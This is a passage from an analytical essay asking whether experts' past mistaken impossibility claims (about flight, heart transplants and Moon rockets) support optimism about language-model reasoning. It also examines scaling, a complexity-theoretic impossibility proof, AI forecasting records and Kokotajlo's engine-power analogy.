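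A much better example is Frank Macfarlane Burnet, an immunologist who shared the 1960 Nobel Prize for work on how the body comes to tolerate foreign tissue. In a 1961 article quoted in the University of Pittsburgh's *Transplantation Immunology*, Burnet considered whether tissue from a genetically different donor could survive in a patient. He judged the outlook at the time "highly unfavorable to success".

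Burnet had good reasons. Surgeons had transplanted kidneys between identical twins since 1954, but a twin's body doesn't treat the organ as foreign. When Thomas Starzl developed his liver operation in 1958 and 1959, surgeons still had no way to prevent rejection in other patients.

The outlook for kidneys improved almost at once. By 1963 Starzl was keeping transplanted kidneys alive with steroids and azathioprine, a drug that slows the multiplication of immune cells. Burnet's pessimism fitted the next fifteen years of heart transplantation rather well. He was also describing only the outlook at the time, so he can't fairly be listed among people who called transplantation impossible.

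### Joining vessels and replacing the heart

A transplanted organ needs a blood supply, and stitched vessels used to leak or clot. Around 1902 the French surgeon Alexis Carrel found a reliable way to join them. He placed three stitches at equal distances around the cut ends and pulled them taut, which turned the round opening into a triangle whose straight sides were easy to sew. In 1905 he and Charles Guthrie used such methods to attach a puppy's heart to the vessels in a larger dog's neck, where it beat for about two hours.

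Carrel's kidney experiments separated the surgical problem from the biological one. A dog could live on its own kidney after Carrel took it out and sewed it back in. A kidney from another dog soon failed, although he joined the vessels the same way.

Surgeons also had to keep the patient alive without a working heart. Francica and colleagues describe two solutions. Wilfred Bigelow showed that cooling a dog slows its metabolism and lengthens the time it can safely go without circulation from about 8 minutes to 30. In 1953 John Gibbon performed the first open-heart operation with a heart-lung machine, which drains blood from the veins, adds oxygen and pumps it back into an artery. John Kirklin used an improved version for a series of operations in 1955.

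Richard Lower and Norman Shumway worked out the heart transplant operation on dogs at Stanford. They left the back walls of the recipient's two upper heart chambers in place and sewed the new heart to them, so they didn't have to join each vein separately. According to *A Pioneer of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, they reported in 1959 that one of their dogs had lived for eight days. The next year they wrote that a transplanted heart would probably last for the animal's normal lifespan if something could stop the immune system from destroying it.

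Christiaan Barnard used their technique in Cape Town on 3 December 1967, when he gave Louis Washkansky the heart of a woman killed in a road accident. He used radiation and three drugs, including azathioprine and a steroid, to prevent rejection. Washkansky died eighteen days later of pneumonia and acute rejection, according to *Heart Transplant*, a 2025 review. Larger doses could reduce the risk of rejection, but they left the patient less able to fight infections.

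### The first wave and its failure

In 1943, Peter Medawar and Thomas Gibson showed that rejection is an immune response. When a patient received skin from the same donor twice, the body destroyed the second graft faster than the first, much as it responds faster to a disease it has fought before. Ten years later, Medawar's group injected mice with a donor's cells before birth and found that the grown mice accepted skin from that donor. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings quote a description of this result as "a blinding beacon of hope". The method could not directly help adults with failing hearts, because their immune systems were already mature.

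Surgeons around the world performed more than 100 heart transplants in the year after Barnard's first. His second patient, the dentist Philip Blaiberg, lived for 19 months, and *The first human heart transplant and further advances in cardiac transplantation* credits him more than any other single factor with sustaining some optimism. Most patients died much sooner. Even Shumway, who knew the operation better than almost anyone, lost his first patient after about two weeks. By 1971, 146 of the first 170 recipients had died.

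Most hospitals then stopped performing heart transplants. *History of Heart Transplantation* calls the 1970s the "disenchantment period" and says only four centres kept their programmes going, in Cape Town, Stanford, Richmond and Paris.

### Finding rejection early and suppressing it

At first, doctors looked for indirect signs of rejection, such as weaker electrical signals from the heart. According to *Heart Transplant Rejection*, Philip Caves proposed a more direct method in 1973. He passed a thin instrument through a vein into the heart and snipped off tiny pieces of muscle, which a pathologist could examine for damage. Doctors could then give strong treatment when rejection had begun and reduce the doses when it had not. The Stanford team also used antithymocyte globulin, which contains antibodies that attack immune cells called T cells.

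Ciclosporin came from outside transplant surgery. Researchers at the Swiss drug company Sandoz found it in a soil fungus while screening fungi for useful compounds. It blocks a signal that T cells need to multiply, and it harms other dividing cells much less than azathioprine does. Doctors began using it in kidney transplants in 1978, and Stanford began using it in heart transplants in 1980.

| Period and place | Main change in controlling rejection | Alive after one year |
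|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 1968 | Azathioprine and steroids | About 20% |
| Stanford, late 1970s | Biopsies and antithymocyte globulin | About 65% |
| Stanford, early 1980s | Ciclosporin | About 80% |
| United States, recent years | Newer drugs and better care | About 90% |

About four in five American recipients now live at least five years, and half of recipients worldwide live more than about twelve. *Cardiac Transplantation* reports 3,209 heart transplants in the United States in 2016 and lists the shortage of donors as a main limit. Rejection has not been solved, and patients normally take drugs for life to control it. The disease of the coronary arteries that doctors first saw in Blaiberg's transplanted heart is still a major cause of transplant failure after the first year.

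The largest rise in survival in the table came before ciclosporin, at a hospital that had kept operating, which complicates the usual account that the drug rescued heart transplantation. Doctors also did not need a full theory of rejection first. Starzl and Zinkernagel point out that organ transplants succeeded in people before anyone understood why the body accepted them, and that immunologists misunderstood the mechanism for years afterwards.

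### What the case supports

Paget was an expert, but he was wrong to be sure that no discovery could help heart surgery. His mistake lends limited support to people who expect machines to reason, because it gives some reason to distrust equally sweeping claims about what machines can never do.

The transplant case, however, counts against scaling as the way to reach genuine reasoning. In 1968 dozens of teams repeatedly performed essentially the same operation, and most of their patients soon died. Patients' immune systems attacked the new hearts however well surgeons stitched and however many transplants had been done. Someone who said in 1969 that transplants would work one day, but that doing more of them would not be enough, would have been right. Marcus holds a similar position about scaling and general intelligence.

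However, Marcus can't use heart transplantation to show that language models face an obstacle like rejection. Transplant doctors could examine a dead patient's heart and see what had destroyed it, but critics of language models, such as Marcus and Sutton, disagree about what is missing from the models. Scaling also has a better record than the operations of 1968, because the loss of language models has fallen fairly predictably as developers have added compute.

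Defenders of scaling can also reply that scaling may supply the missing knowledge. Stanford's record supports a modest version of this reply. Its team kept performing transplants after other hospitals had stopped, so it had patients to study and could learn from them how to detect and treat rejection. Similarly, developers could use reinforcement learning on hard problems only once pretraining had produced models that sometimes solved them.

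The bolder version is that larger models will do the research themselves. A language model can work on AI, and Davidson thinks such work is already speeding up the research. If a model discovered the method that language models lacked, the people who paid for larger models would have been right to do so, even though size alone had not been enough. Transplanted hearts can't do research, and this difference considerably weakens the lesson about rejection.

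The reply also changes the claim. A model that invents a new way of training has changed the basic method, so its success would not show that scaling alone produces reasoning. Models may also be unable to find the remedy without human help if they lack something that research itself requires, such as a reliable way to learn from failed experiments over many months. Their new proofs in mathematics are encouraging, but a model can use a proof checker to find out whether a proof is right. To test a new training method, researchers may have to train a large model with it, much as doctors had to give ciclosporin to patients to test the drug.

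## What past mistakes about impossibility can prove

Le Conte, Newcomb and Paget were experts, and they were wrong about what people would never manage to do. Nobody disputes this part of the argument from failed predictions. The disputed claims are that doubts about language models are similar to theirs in the relevant ways, and that such doubts are probably mistaken. A list of quotations, however long, doesn't establish either claim.

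### Clarke's law and two discouraged pioneers

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke gave the argument its most famous form in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). By his "first law", a distinguished but elderly scientist who says that something is possible is almost certainly right, but one who says that something is impossible is "very probably wrong". (In physics, Clarke explained, elderly means over thirty.)

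Clarke meant the law half as a joke, but he also seriously explained why experts go wrong. Sometimes they don't allow for decisive facts that are still undiscovered, which Clarke called a failure of imagination. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could never learn what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, scientists were working it out from the colours in starlight. Clarke called it a failure of nerve when an expert already has all the facts but can't accept what follows from them.

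His examples included Newcomb and the chemist A. W. Bickerton, who argued in 1926 that nobody could shoot anything to the Moon. To escape the Earth's gravity, an object needs about 15,000 calories of energy per gram, and nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500. Bickerton concluded that the explosive couldn't even lift itself. His figures were about right, but a rocket doesn't have to carry all its fuel away from the Earth. It burns most of the fuel early and leaves the exhaust behind. Each Saturn V that took astronauts to the Moon weighed about 3,000 tonnes at launch and sent less than 50 tonnes toward it.

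Clarke's explanation is a better test than his law. Anyone who accuses critics of language models of a failure of nerve has to show that facts the critics already accept settle the matter. A critic who still denied in December 2026 that language models can find new mathematics could fairly be accused of one. A critic who doubts that more scaling will produce general intelligence isn't ignoring any fact that settles the question.

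In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky strengthened the argument with examples of extremely well-informed people who were wrong. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the two of them flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he had a reactor working by the end of 1942.

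Wilbur told the story himself in a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908, and added that he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. In other accounts he said "not in our lifetime", or a thousand years, so the exact figure is doubtful. It is clearer why he was pessimistic. The brothers had just tested a glider whose wings gave only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures, and Wilbur extrapolated from that setback before he knew its cause. That autumn they measured some 200 miniature wings in a home-made wind tunnel and found that one of the published constants was far too high.

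The story about Fermi comes from the recollections of another physicist, Leo Szilard. Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by that, he said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Fermi hadn't called anything impossible, and things with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten, so a single case is weak evidence that he judged badly. Within weeks, experiments had shown that splitting uranium releases spare neutrons, and Fermi helped to carry out one of them. (Yudkowsky also remembered Fermi putting fission power fifty years off in 1940, but admitted to having lost the source.)

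Both men misjudged how soon or how likely something was, which is a different mistake from Le Conte's. Yudkowsky draws the suitably limited lesson that even insiders may not see a breakthrough coming. He points out that hearing "fifty years" is no sign that one is near, because people were also saying it some sixty years before he wrote.

### The predictions nobody collects

*The Experts Speak* (1984), by Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky, collects confident statements by authorities who turned out to be wrong. A collection of correct statements would be less interesting to read. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines or attempts to square the circle, double the cube or trisect the angle. The Academy was right about all four, although physicists didn't formulate the conservation of energy, which rules out perpetual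 motion, until the 1840s, and mathematicians didn't prove the other three impossible with ruler and compass until 1837 and 1882.

Computer science has its own examples of impossibility, and *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists many, including undecidability. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, and nobody expects a new invention to overturn his proof.

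A calculation shows how much the missing cases matter. Suppose experts have declared 10,000 things impossible, and someone collecting amusing mistakes records 60% of the wrong declarations but only 0.1% of the right ones.

| Declarations that were wrong | Wrong ones collected | Right ones collected | Wrong share of the collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| 10% | 600 | 9 | 99% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 5 | 99.8% |

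The collection would look much the same whether experts who say "impossible" are wrong 10% or 50% of the time, so it hardly helps anyone estimate how often they are wrong. A reader who treats it as a fair sample will conclude that they are nearly always wrong, even if they are right nine times out of ten. Estimating the rate would also require the total number of such declarations, which nobody has counted. Without that number, Clarke had no way of knowing that elderly scientists are "very probably wrong" when they call something impossible.

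Time makes the bias worse. A single flight refuted Le Conte, but no event will ever confirm that nothing travels faster than light. Even when a declaration of impossibility is correct, the feat just looks like something that hasn't happened yet. Isaac Asimov partly allowed for this in a corollary to Clarke's law, suggesting that when the public rallies with great fervour to an idea that elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right.

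Lists of mistaken doubts also leave out failed predictions of success. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion power within two decades, but no fusion power station exists yet. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be solving the hardest problems in science by about 1978.

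Muehlhauser (2016) checked many such forecasts in their original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and found that later writers often exaggerate them. Simon did write that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that involve dealing flexibly with rough surroundings. The most quoted promise comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which quotes Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains many errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Like the sentence about flying machines attributed to Kelvin, the quotation is widely repeated although its authenticity is doubtful. Carlini repeats it as genuine.

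Even so, the genuine promises support an argument of the same form as the one about flight. In this argument, experts were wrong when they promised thinking machines, so present promises are probably wrong too. Anyone who finds only one of these arguments convincing needs to explain why the other isn't.

Some people doubted the promises and were right, but collections of past predictions seldom include them. In 1961 Minsky said that an IBM 704 computer with more memory might still be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. By Muehlhauser's figures, a 2015 smartphone is nearly three million times as fast as the IBM 704. Minsky also bet that the machine could eventually read handwriting faster than people do. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had admitted he was no expert on computers, replied that these were nice bets, but asked how long he would have to wait and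 whether he would live that long.

### What birds and brains prove

The obvious difference between flight and perpetual motion is that anyone in 1900 could watch birds fly, though they are heavier than air, while nobody has ever seen a machine run forever without fuel. A working natural example proves that something is possible, so any argument that would also rule out the example must be wrong.

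The librarian Mortimer Taube made an argument of this sort in 1961, in one of the earliest books against AI. He thought machine intelligence was impossible because of Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Muehlhauser replies that human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so it can hardly rule out intelligent machines. This is a good answer to Taube if one accepts that a brain is a physical system.

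Existence proofs don't help much in choosing a method. Birds showed that flight was possible, but not how a person should do it. For centuries inventors tried flapping, the one method they had seen work. It took until 2010 for a pilot to keep a flapping, human-powered aircraft level for about twenty seconds, after a car had towed it into the air. The philosopher Jerry Fodor put the general point bluntly: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle". Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use his line as a motto in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, where they accept that cognition may be computation but deny that engineers could feasibly recreate it.

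Brains differ from language models in ways that may matter. By about age twelve, a child has heard perhaps a hundred million words, roughly a ten-thousandth of the text used to train Chinchilla. The child also has a body, and a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. So although brains show that machines can reason in principle, which many critics of language models already believe, they don't show whether a network trained on text can.

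Only a language model that reasons could prove that language models can reason. The proofs of late 2026 come close to showing this in mathematics, for anyone who judges by correct answers to new problems. They also make the historical argument unnecessary there, because the comparison with flight is mostly useful before there is a working example. Once Wilbur Wright was flying in front of crowds in 1908, nobody needed to defend aeroplanes by pointing out that experts had been wrong before.

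### The tree and the Moon

Hubert Dreyfus compared early AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the Moon. Every metre really does bring the man closer, and his reports are accurate until he runs out of tree. (In a popular version, which Dreyfus credited to his brother Stuart, the climber is a monkey.)

Carlini used to believe something similar about language models, and he illustrates the belief with towers and hot-air balloons. A taller tower gets you nearer the Moon, and a balloon goes much higher than any tower, but you still need a rocket to get there. He replies that known physical laws explain why towers and balloons fail. A plain steel column would collapse under its own weight if it were a few kilometres tall. A balloon floats only where the surrounding air is dense enough, and none has risen much above 50 kilometres. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres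 away, so an engineer can rule out both methods without building anything.

No comparable calculation exists for language models. Instead, Carlini writes, people draw a line they think the models won't cross, and when a model crosses it they draw another. He had drawn such lines himself. Around 2021 he thought training on next-word prediction could never produce text that stays coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He asks doubters to commit in advance to a line whose crossing would change their minds. In March 2025 he suggested that producing new knowledge might be the last line left, while admitting that "new" is hard to define. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture or the Riemann hypothesis would surely be new knowledge by any ordinary definition.

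Language models have kept improving, but this alone doesn't show that they will reach genuine reasoning. Someone climbing a very tall tree to reach the Moon would also report steady progress. Stronger evidence is that models have done things critics said in advance they couldn't, because the critics chose those tasks as the places where the method ought to fail. Developers also added reinforcement learning and other new methods along the way, so the progress is better evidence for language models than for scaling alone.

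Carlini still expected something fundamental to get in the way eventually, though he had "no earthly idea" what it would be. He also gives an example of progress that stopped for reasons other than physics. NASA's share of American federal spending grew about tenfold in the three years after 1958, and then fourfold in the next four. The share then fell by half within five years, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, though somebody extending the earlier trend might have expected a base there and people on Mars.

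Dreyfus had a better case against the AI of his own day. In 1965 he criticised programs that followed explicit rules, and Muehlhauser judges this critique largely correct, "in a way that seems quite impressive in hindsight". But Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" couldn't do something when he meant a digital computer programmed in that style. The broader wording looks worse now, because language models also run on digital computers.

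Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more careful. He doubted that existing computers were suited to recognising patterns and translating languages, but never suggested that machines could not do these things. In 1961 he said the tasks might need a different kind of computer, in which no single component does anything simple or easy to describe. That is a fair description of a neural network, although engineers now run these networks as programs on ordinary hardware.

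### A modern proof of impossibility

Van Rooij and colleagues' argument is closer to the calculation that rules out the tower. They claim to prove that making a human-like mind by machine learning is intractable, meaning the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could handle realistic cases. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, and make her task as easy as they can.

- Human behaviour is the product of some computation, so a program that imitates it exists.
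- Ingenia can collect error-free examples of situations paired with what people might do in them.
- She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- Her program must fit into a fixed amount of memory, though she can buy more.
- She needs only a modest chance of finding a program that does slightly better than random guessing.

In symbols, she is looking for a program A for which

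Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. If a person might do any of 5 behaviours out of a possible 100, a random choice looks human 5% of the time, so Ingenia has to beat 5% by a margin ε(n), where n is the length of the situation's description. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

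The proof connects her task with a puzzle. The input is a set of strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short, fast program can predict every label or no short program can predict them noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding out which is true is intractable.

A fast version of Ingenia's learning method would make the puzzle easy. Someone could use it to train a program on some of the labelled strings, then test the program on 10,000 new ones. If the program got 5,500 labels right, which would practically never happen by luck, the labels must be predictable, but if repeated attempts all stayed near 5,000, the labels must be unpredictable. Since the puzzle is intractable, no fast version of the method can exist.

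Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They apply the same conclusion to individual abilities such as language and reasoning. They write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough, which makes their conclusion hard to refute by observation.

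Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds that the examples in the story come from human behaviour, while the proof allows them to come from any source that a computer can sample quickly. Such a source could be a cipher designed to make its output look random. Computer scientists have known roughly since the 1980s that no method can learn from every such source. The proof shows the same thing, but Ingenia only has to learn from one source, human behaviour.

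The same proof would work if we replaced "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs". It would then show that computers can't learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, though they have done so since 2012. It would even show that they can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because logic puzzles are hard in general. Human behaviour has a lot of structure for a learner to exploit. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves.

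A defender could answer that people with pen and paper can carry out any procedure, including a cipher, so human behaviour does contain the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that learning becomes much easier if the examples include what people write on the paper. If they don't, the task becomes unnatural, since no one thinks a mind has to predict the output of a secret code without the key. He doesn't claim to have proved that machine learning will succeed, and nobody else has proved it.

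Children are also a problem for the theorem's conclusion. They learn to behave like people within a few years, partly by observing people. They can do this because they are born with a brain suited to human life, but they would be very bad at learning ciphers from examples. An artificial learner could likewise be good at learning human behaviour and bad at learning almost everything else the proof covers. Experiments are needed to find out whether present networks have the right built-in tendencies.

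Van Rooij and colleagues' argument closely resembles the arguments against flight. Newcomb applied a true law about bodies of the same shape to machines whose designers could change the shape and the speed. Van Rooij and colleagues similarly apply a true theorem about every possible source of examples to a source with a structure of its own. Both arguments would also rule out things we know are possible. By Newcomb's reasoning, a bird the size of a sparrow could fly but one the size of a swan could not. The similarity doesn't prove the modern argument wrong. Guerzhoy had to find the gap in it to do that, just as one has to read Newcomb to see that he left out speed.

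We might not learn much about reasoning even from a repaired proof, because Ingenia's test requires a program to imitate what people do, including their mistakes. A program that proved theorems by methods no human would think of could fail the test and still be excellent at mathematics.

The theorem also depends on the belief that a large family of problems, called NP-hard, has no fast solution. Nearly all specialists believe this, but nobody has proved it. In October 2026, a stronger belief of the same sort, the exponential-time hypothesis of 1999, turned out to be false. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for *n* true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of some fixed multiple of *n*. OpenAI's AI found an algorithm that beats this limit. Computational Complexity's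 *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) called the hypothesis "toast" within days.

The result doesn't affect the weaker belief behind Ingenia's theorem, and it is useless in practice. According to *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026), the algorithm just tries every possibility on any input small enough to fit into a computer's memory. The result is still a good example for Clarke's side, since a machine overturned a limit that experts had trusted for 27 years. It is also another reason to ask whether somebody has proved a claimed limit, assumed it, or merely failed to get past it.

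### Forecasts about AI, too early and too late

Most early forecasters of AI were too optimistic. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in which 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years and another 32% within 50. No such machine existed by 2022, so more than half of them had expected it too soon. The remaining 42% had expected it to take longer than 50 years. Accounts that treat Simon and Minsky as typical rarely mention these results.

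In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* finds that by 2023 their forecasts looked "just right" overall, though the newsletter Planned Obsolescence concludes that the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 still surprised most experts. The 2016 answers also depended heavily on the wording of the questions. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than people within 45 years, but predicted that automating all jobs would take 122 years.

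Since early 2025, people have commonly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

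| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
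| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The mathematics forecast is the most striking, because the researchers made it in December 2024 and were off by 28 years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

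Todd blames some of his errors on how he extended trends. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often assumed a pace midway between the old one and the new one. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test looks tiny but is a doubling, and another doubling from 10% would lead to 20%, not 12%.

Not every forecast was too low. Most people expected AI to have little visible effect on employment and GDP by now, and they were right. Accuracy also varied between groups of forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a group whose median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close. The group expected 40% on FrontierMath and the result was 40.7%, though its forecast for a test of computer hacking was 20 points too low. Most members of the panel that Todd joined in August 2025 expected less than 32% on FrontierMath even a year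 later.

It also depends on which forecasts you count. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions. By August, five of the twelve had come due, and only one of those had come true, the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so the low score is unsurprising. A forecast that misses its deadline can also be close to right. The ledger counts the forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 as a failure, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies.

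History therefore doesn't give us a fixed correction for expert predictions. Someone who had learned from Newcomb's mistake to distrust pessimists would have believed Simon in 1957, while someone who had learned from Simon's mistake to distrust optimists might well have predicted the first great AI proof for 2054. A better lesson is to be less certain, but few people seem to have learned it. In Carlini's *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, readers had to predict various AI results by giving ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could turn out right, even though readers were free to answer "between 0 and 100".

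## Engine power as a model for computing power

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people learned to fly soon after engines became powerful enough for their weight, and that machines may match human abilities soon after computers become powerful enough. His argument is more specific than a list of experts' wrong predictions about flight because it proposes a cause, which readers can check against the engines that early inventors used.

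### Shorty, Longs and the graph

Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, presents the argument as two matching dialogues between characters called Shorty and Longs, one about AI and the other about flying machines in the late 1800s.

Shorty thinks the size of a neural network and how long it trains matter most in AI. In 2021 the biggest artificial network was about a thousandth the size of a human brain. Once developers can train one as big as a brain for as long as a human lifetime, Shorty expects the remaining details to take only a few years. The nineteenth-century Shorty makes a similar forecast about flight, expecting flying machines within a few years of the first engines that produce more power per pound than a bird's muscles.

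Longs replies that nobody knows what the key variables are. Nobody knows why brains learn from much less data than artificial networks or, in the other dialogue, how birds soar for miles without flapping and steer without crashing. Evolution needed billions of generations to produce brains and birds, so Longs doubts that engineers will quickly work out the details.

Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable before he had any data. He then looked up the Wrights' engine, found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle, and hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines. The resulting graph shows that engines improved over time and matched bird muscle at about the time of the first flight. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented flight but not in which decade. Guessing before seeing the data was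 good practice, but he already knew when the Wrights flew, so this was an easier test than a real forecast.

He acknowledges that the list of engines is incomplete, that many of the steam figures include the weight of a whole locomotive, and that the figure for bird muscle comes from one species. He doesn't think correcting these would change the overall result much.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar argument about brains. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". He estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions per second to do the work of a human retina, and 100 trillion to do the work of the whole brain, which is about 100,000 times larger. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) forecast that cheap machines would reach this level in the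 2020s. Graphics cards for video games roughly reached it in the first years of that decade.

John McCarthy, who named the field of AI, read an early version of Moravec's argument and doubted it. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that there was no guarantee the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. He suspected that the computers of 1976 would be powerful enough if somebody programmed them well enough, but he allowed that the shortest path might well include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted.

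### How power can replace ingenuity

Kokotajlo claims that when power is plentiful, more designs work, so inventors find a working one sooner. He doesn't claim that a bigger engine makes a bad design work, and says that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times as powerful.

Estimates from 1894 illustrate this. Octave Chanute, an American engineer who had collected reports of nearly every attempt to fly, compared three kinds of machine big enough for one person. For each, he estimated how much weight one horsepower could hold up and what share of that weight would be left for the engine after allowing for the frame and pilot.

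| Kind of machine | Weight one horsepower can hold up | Share left for the engine | Heaviest usable engine, per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting screws, as in a helicopter | 45 lb | One third | 15 lb |
| Flapping wings | 100 lb | One quarter | 25 lb |
| Fixed wings | 100 lb | One half | 50 lb |

The lightest steam engines of 1890 weighed about 60 pounds per horsepower with their boilers, too heavy for any of the three kinds of machine. An engine weighing 40 pounds per horsepower would have been light enough for fixed wings only, and one weighing 10 pounds per horsepower would have been light enough for all three. An inventor with the lighter engine could therefore have chosen the wrong kind of machine and still had enough lift.

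Kokotajlo's own example of a crude machine was a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip, a small propeller for steering and a low centre of gravity to keep it upright. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity doesn't steady a craft like this. Plenty of power would get it off the ground, but it would tip over unless something kept correcting its balance. Modern drones with several rotors do this with sensors and a small computer that adjust the rotors many times a second.

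### Why a complicated brain proves little

In the second half of his argument, Kokotajlo replies to people who point out how complicated and efficient the brain is. He asks the reader to suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for human-level AI. He argues that in that case the brain would still look exactly as it does now, so its complexity is almost no evidence that the simple network would fail.

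He gives several reasons. Evolved things tend to baffle us even when a simple design would do the same job. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and be hard to carry around and give birth to. A childhood ten times longer would give an animal more training data, but also many more chances to die before having offspring. Natural selection acts on millions of individuals in any case, so clever refinements require almost no extra resources. And much of the brain's built-in structure may be there to make animals want the things that lead to offspring, rather than to make them capable.

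In his view, a sceptic who names something that brains have and AI lacks must also show that AI needs it and that developers won't find it soon after they have enough compute. This is a fair demand, and many popular objections don't meet it. For example, AI may not need the brain's energy efficiency, just as aeroplanes fly despite using far more energy than birds.

But the same reasoning weakens Kokotajlo's own milestone. If we can learn little from the brain's design about what a machine needs, it is not obvious why we should learn more from the brain's size. A machine might need much less computing power than a brain, as McCarthy thought, or much more. Kokotajlo relies on the precedent of flight to make the milestone reasonable, so his case depends heavily on whether engines determined when powered flight was achieved.

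### Maxim, Langley and the Wrights

Three inventors had engines that were adequate for a fixed-wing machine by Chanute's estimates. The best engine is the one with the fewest pounds per horsepower.

| | Maxim, 1894 | Langley, 1903 | Wrights, 1903 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine power | 360 hp | 52 hp | 12 hp |
| Engine weight per horsepower | About 8 lb | 2.4 lb | 15 lb |
| Weight of the whole machine per horsepower | About 22 lb | About 16 lb | About 60 lb |
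| Result | Rose off its rails and crashed | Fell into the river twice | Flew for up to 59 seconds |

The Wrights had the worst engine of the three, and each horsepower had to carry about three times as much weight as in the other machines.

Hiram Maxim's giant steam-driven flying machine shows how power can make up for design mistakes. Maxim had planned for a machine of about 5,000 pounds that would need 250 horsepower. Many parts proved too weak, and replacing them added about 2,000 pounds. Driving the machine through the air also took much more power than he expected, but his engines had more than enough.

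Maxim ran his machine along 1,800 feet of track, with wooden guard rails to stop it from climbing. According to Lewis's *British Aircraft 1809-1914*, it lifted after 200 yards with four people aboard, at about 40 miles an hour, and broke the guard rails. Monash University's *Sir Hiram Maxim* adds that it overturned among the trees and was badly wrecked. The machine had produced enough lift to leave the ground, but it had relied on the rails for steering.

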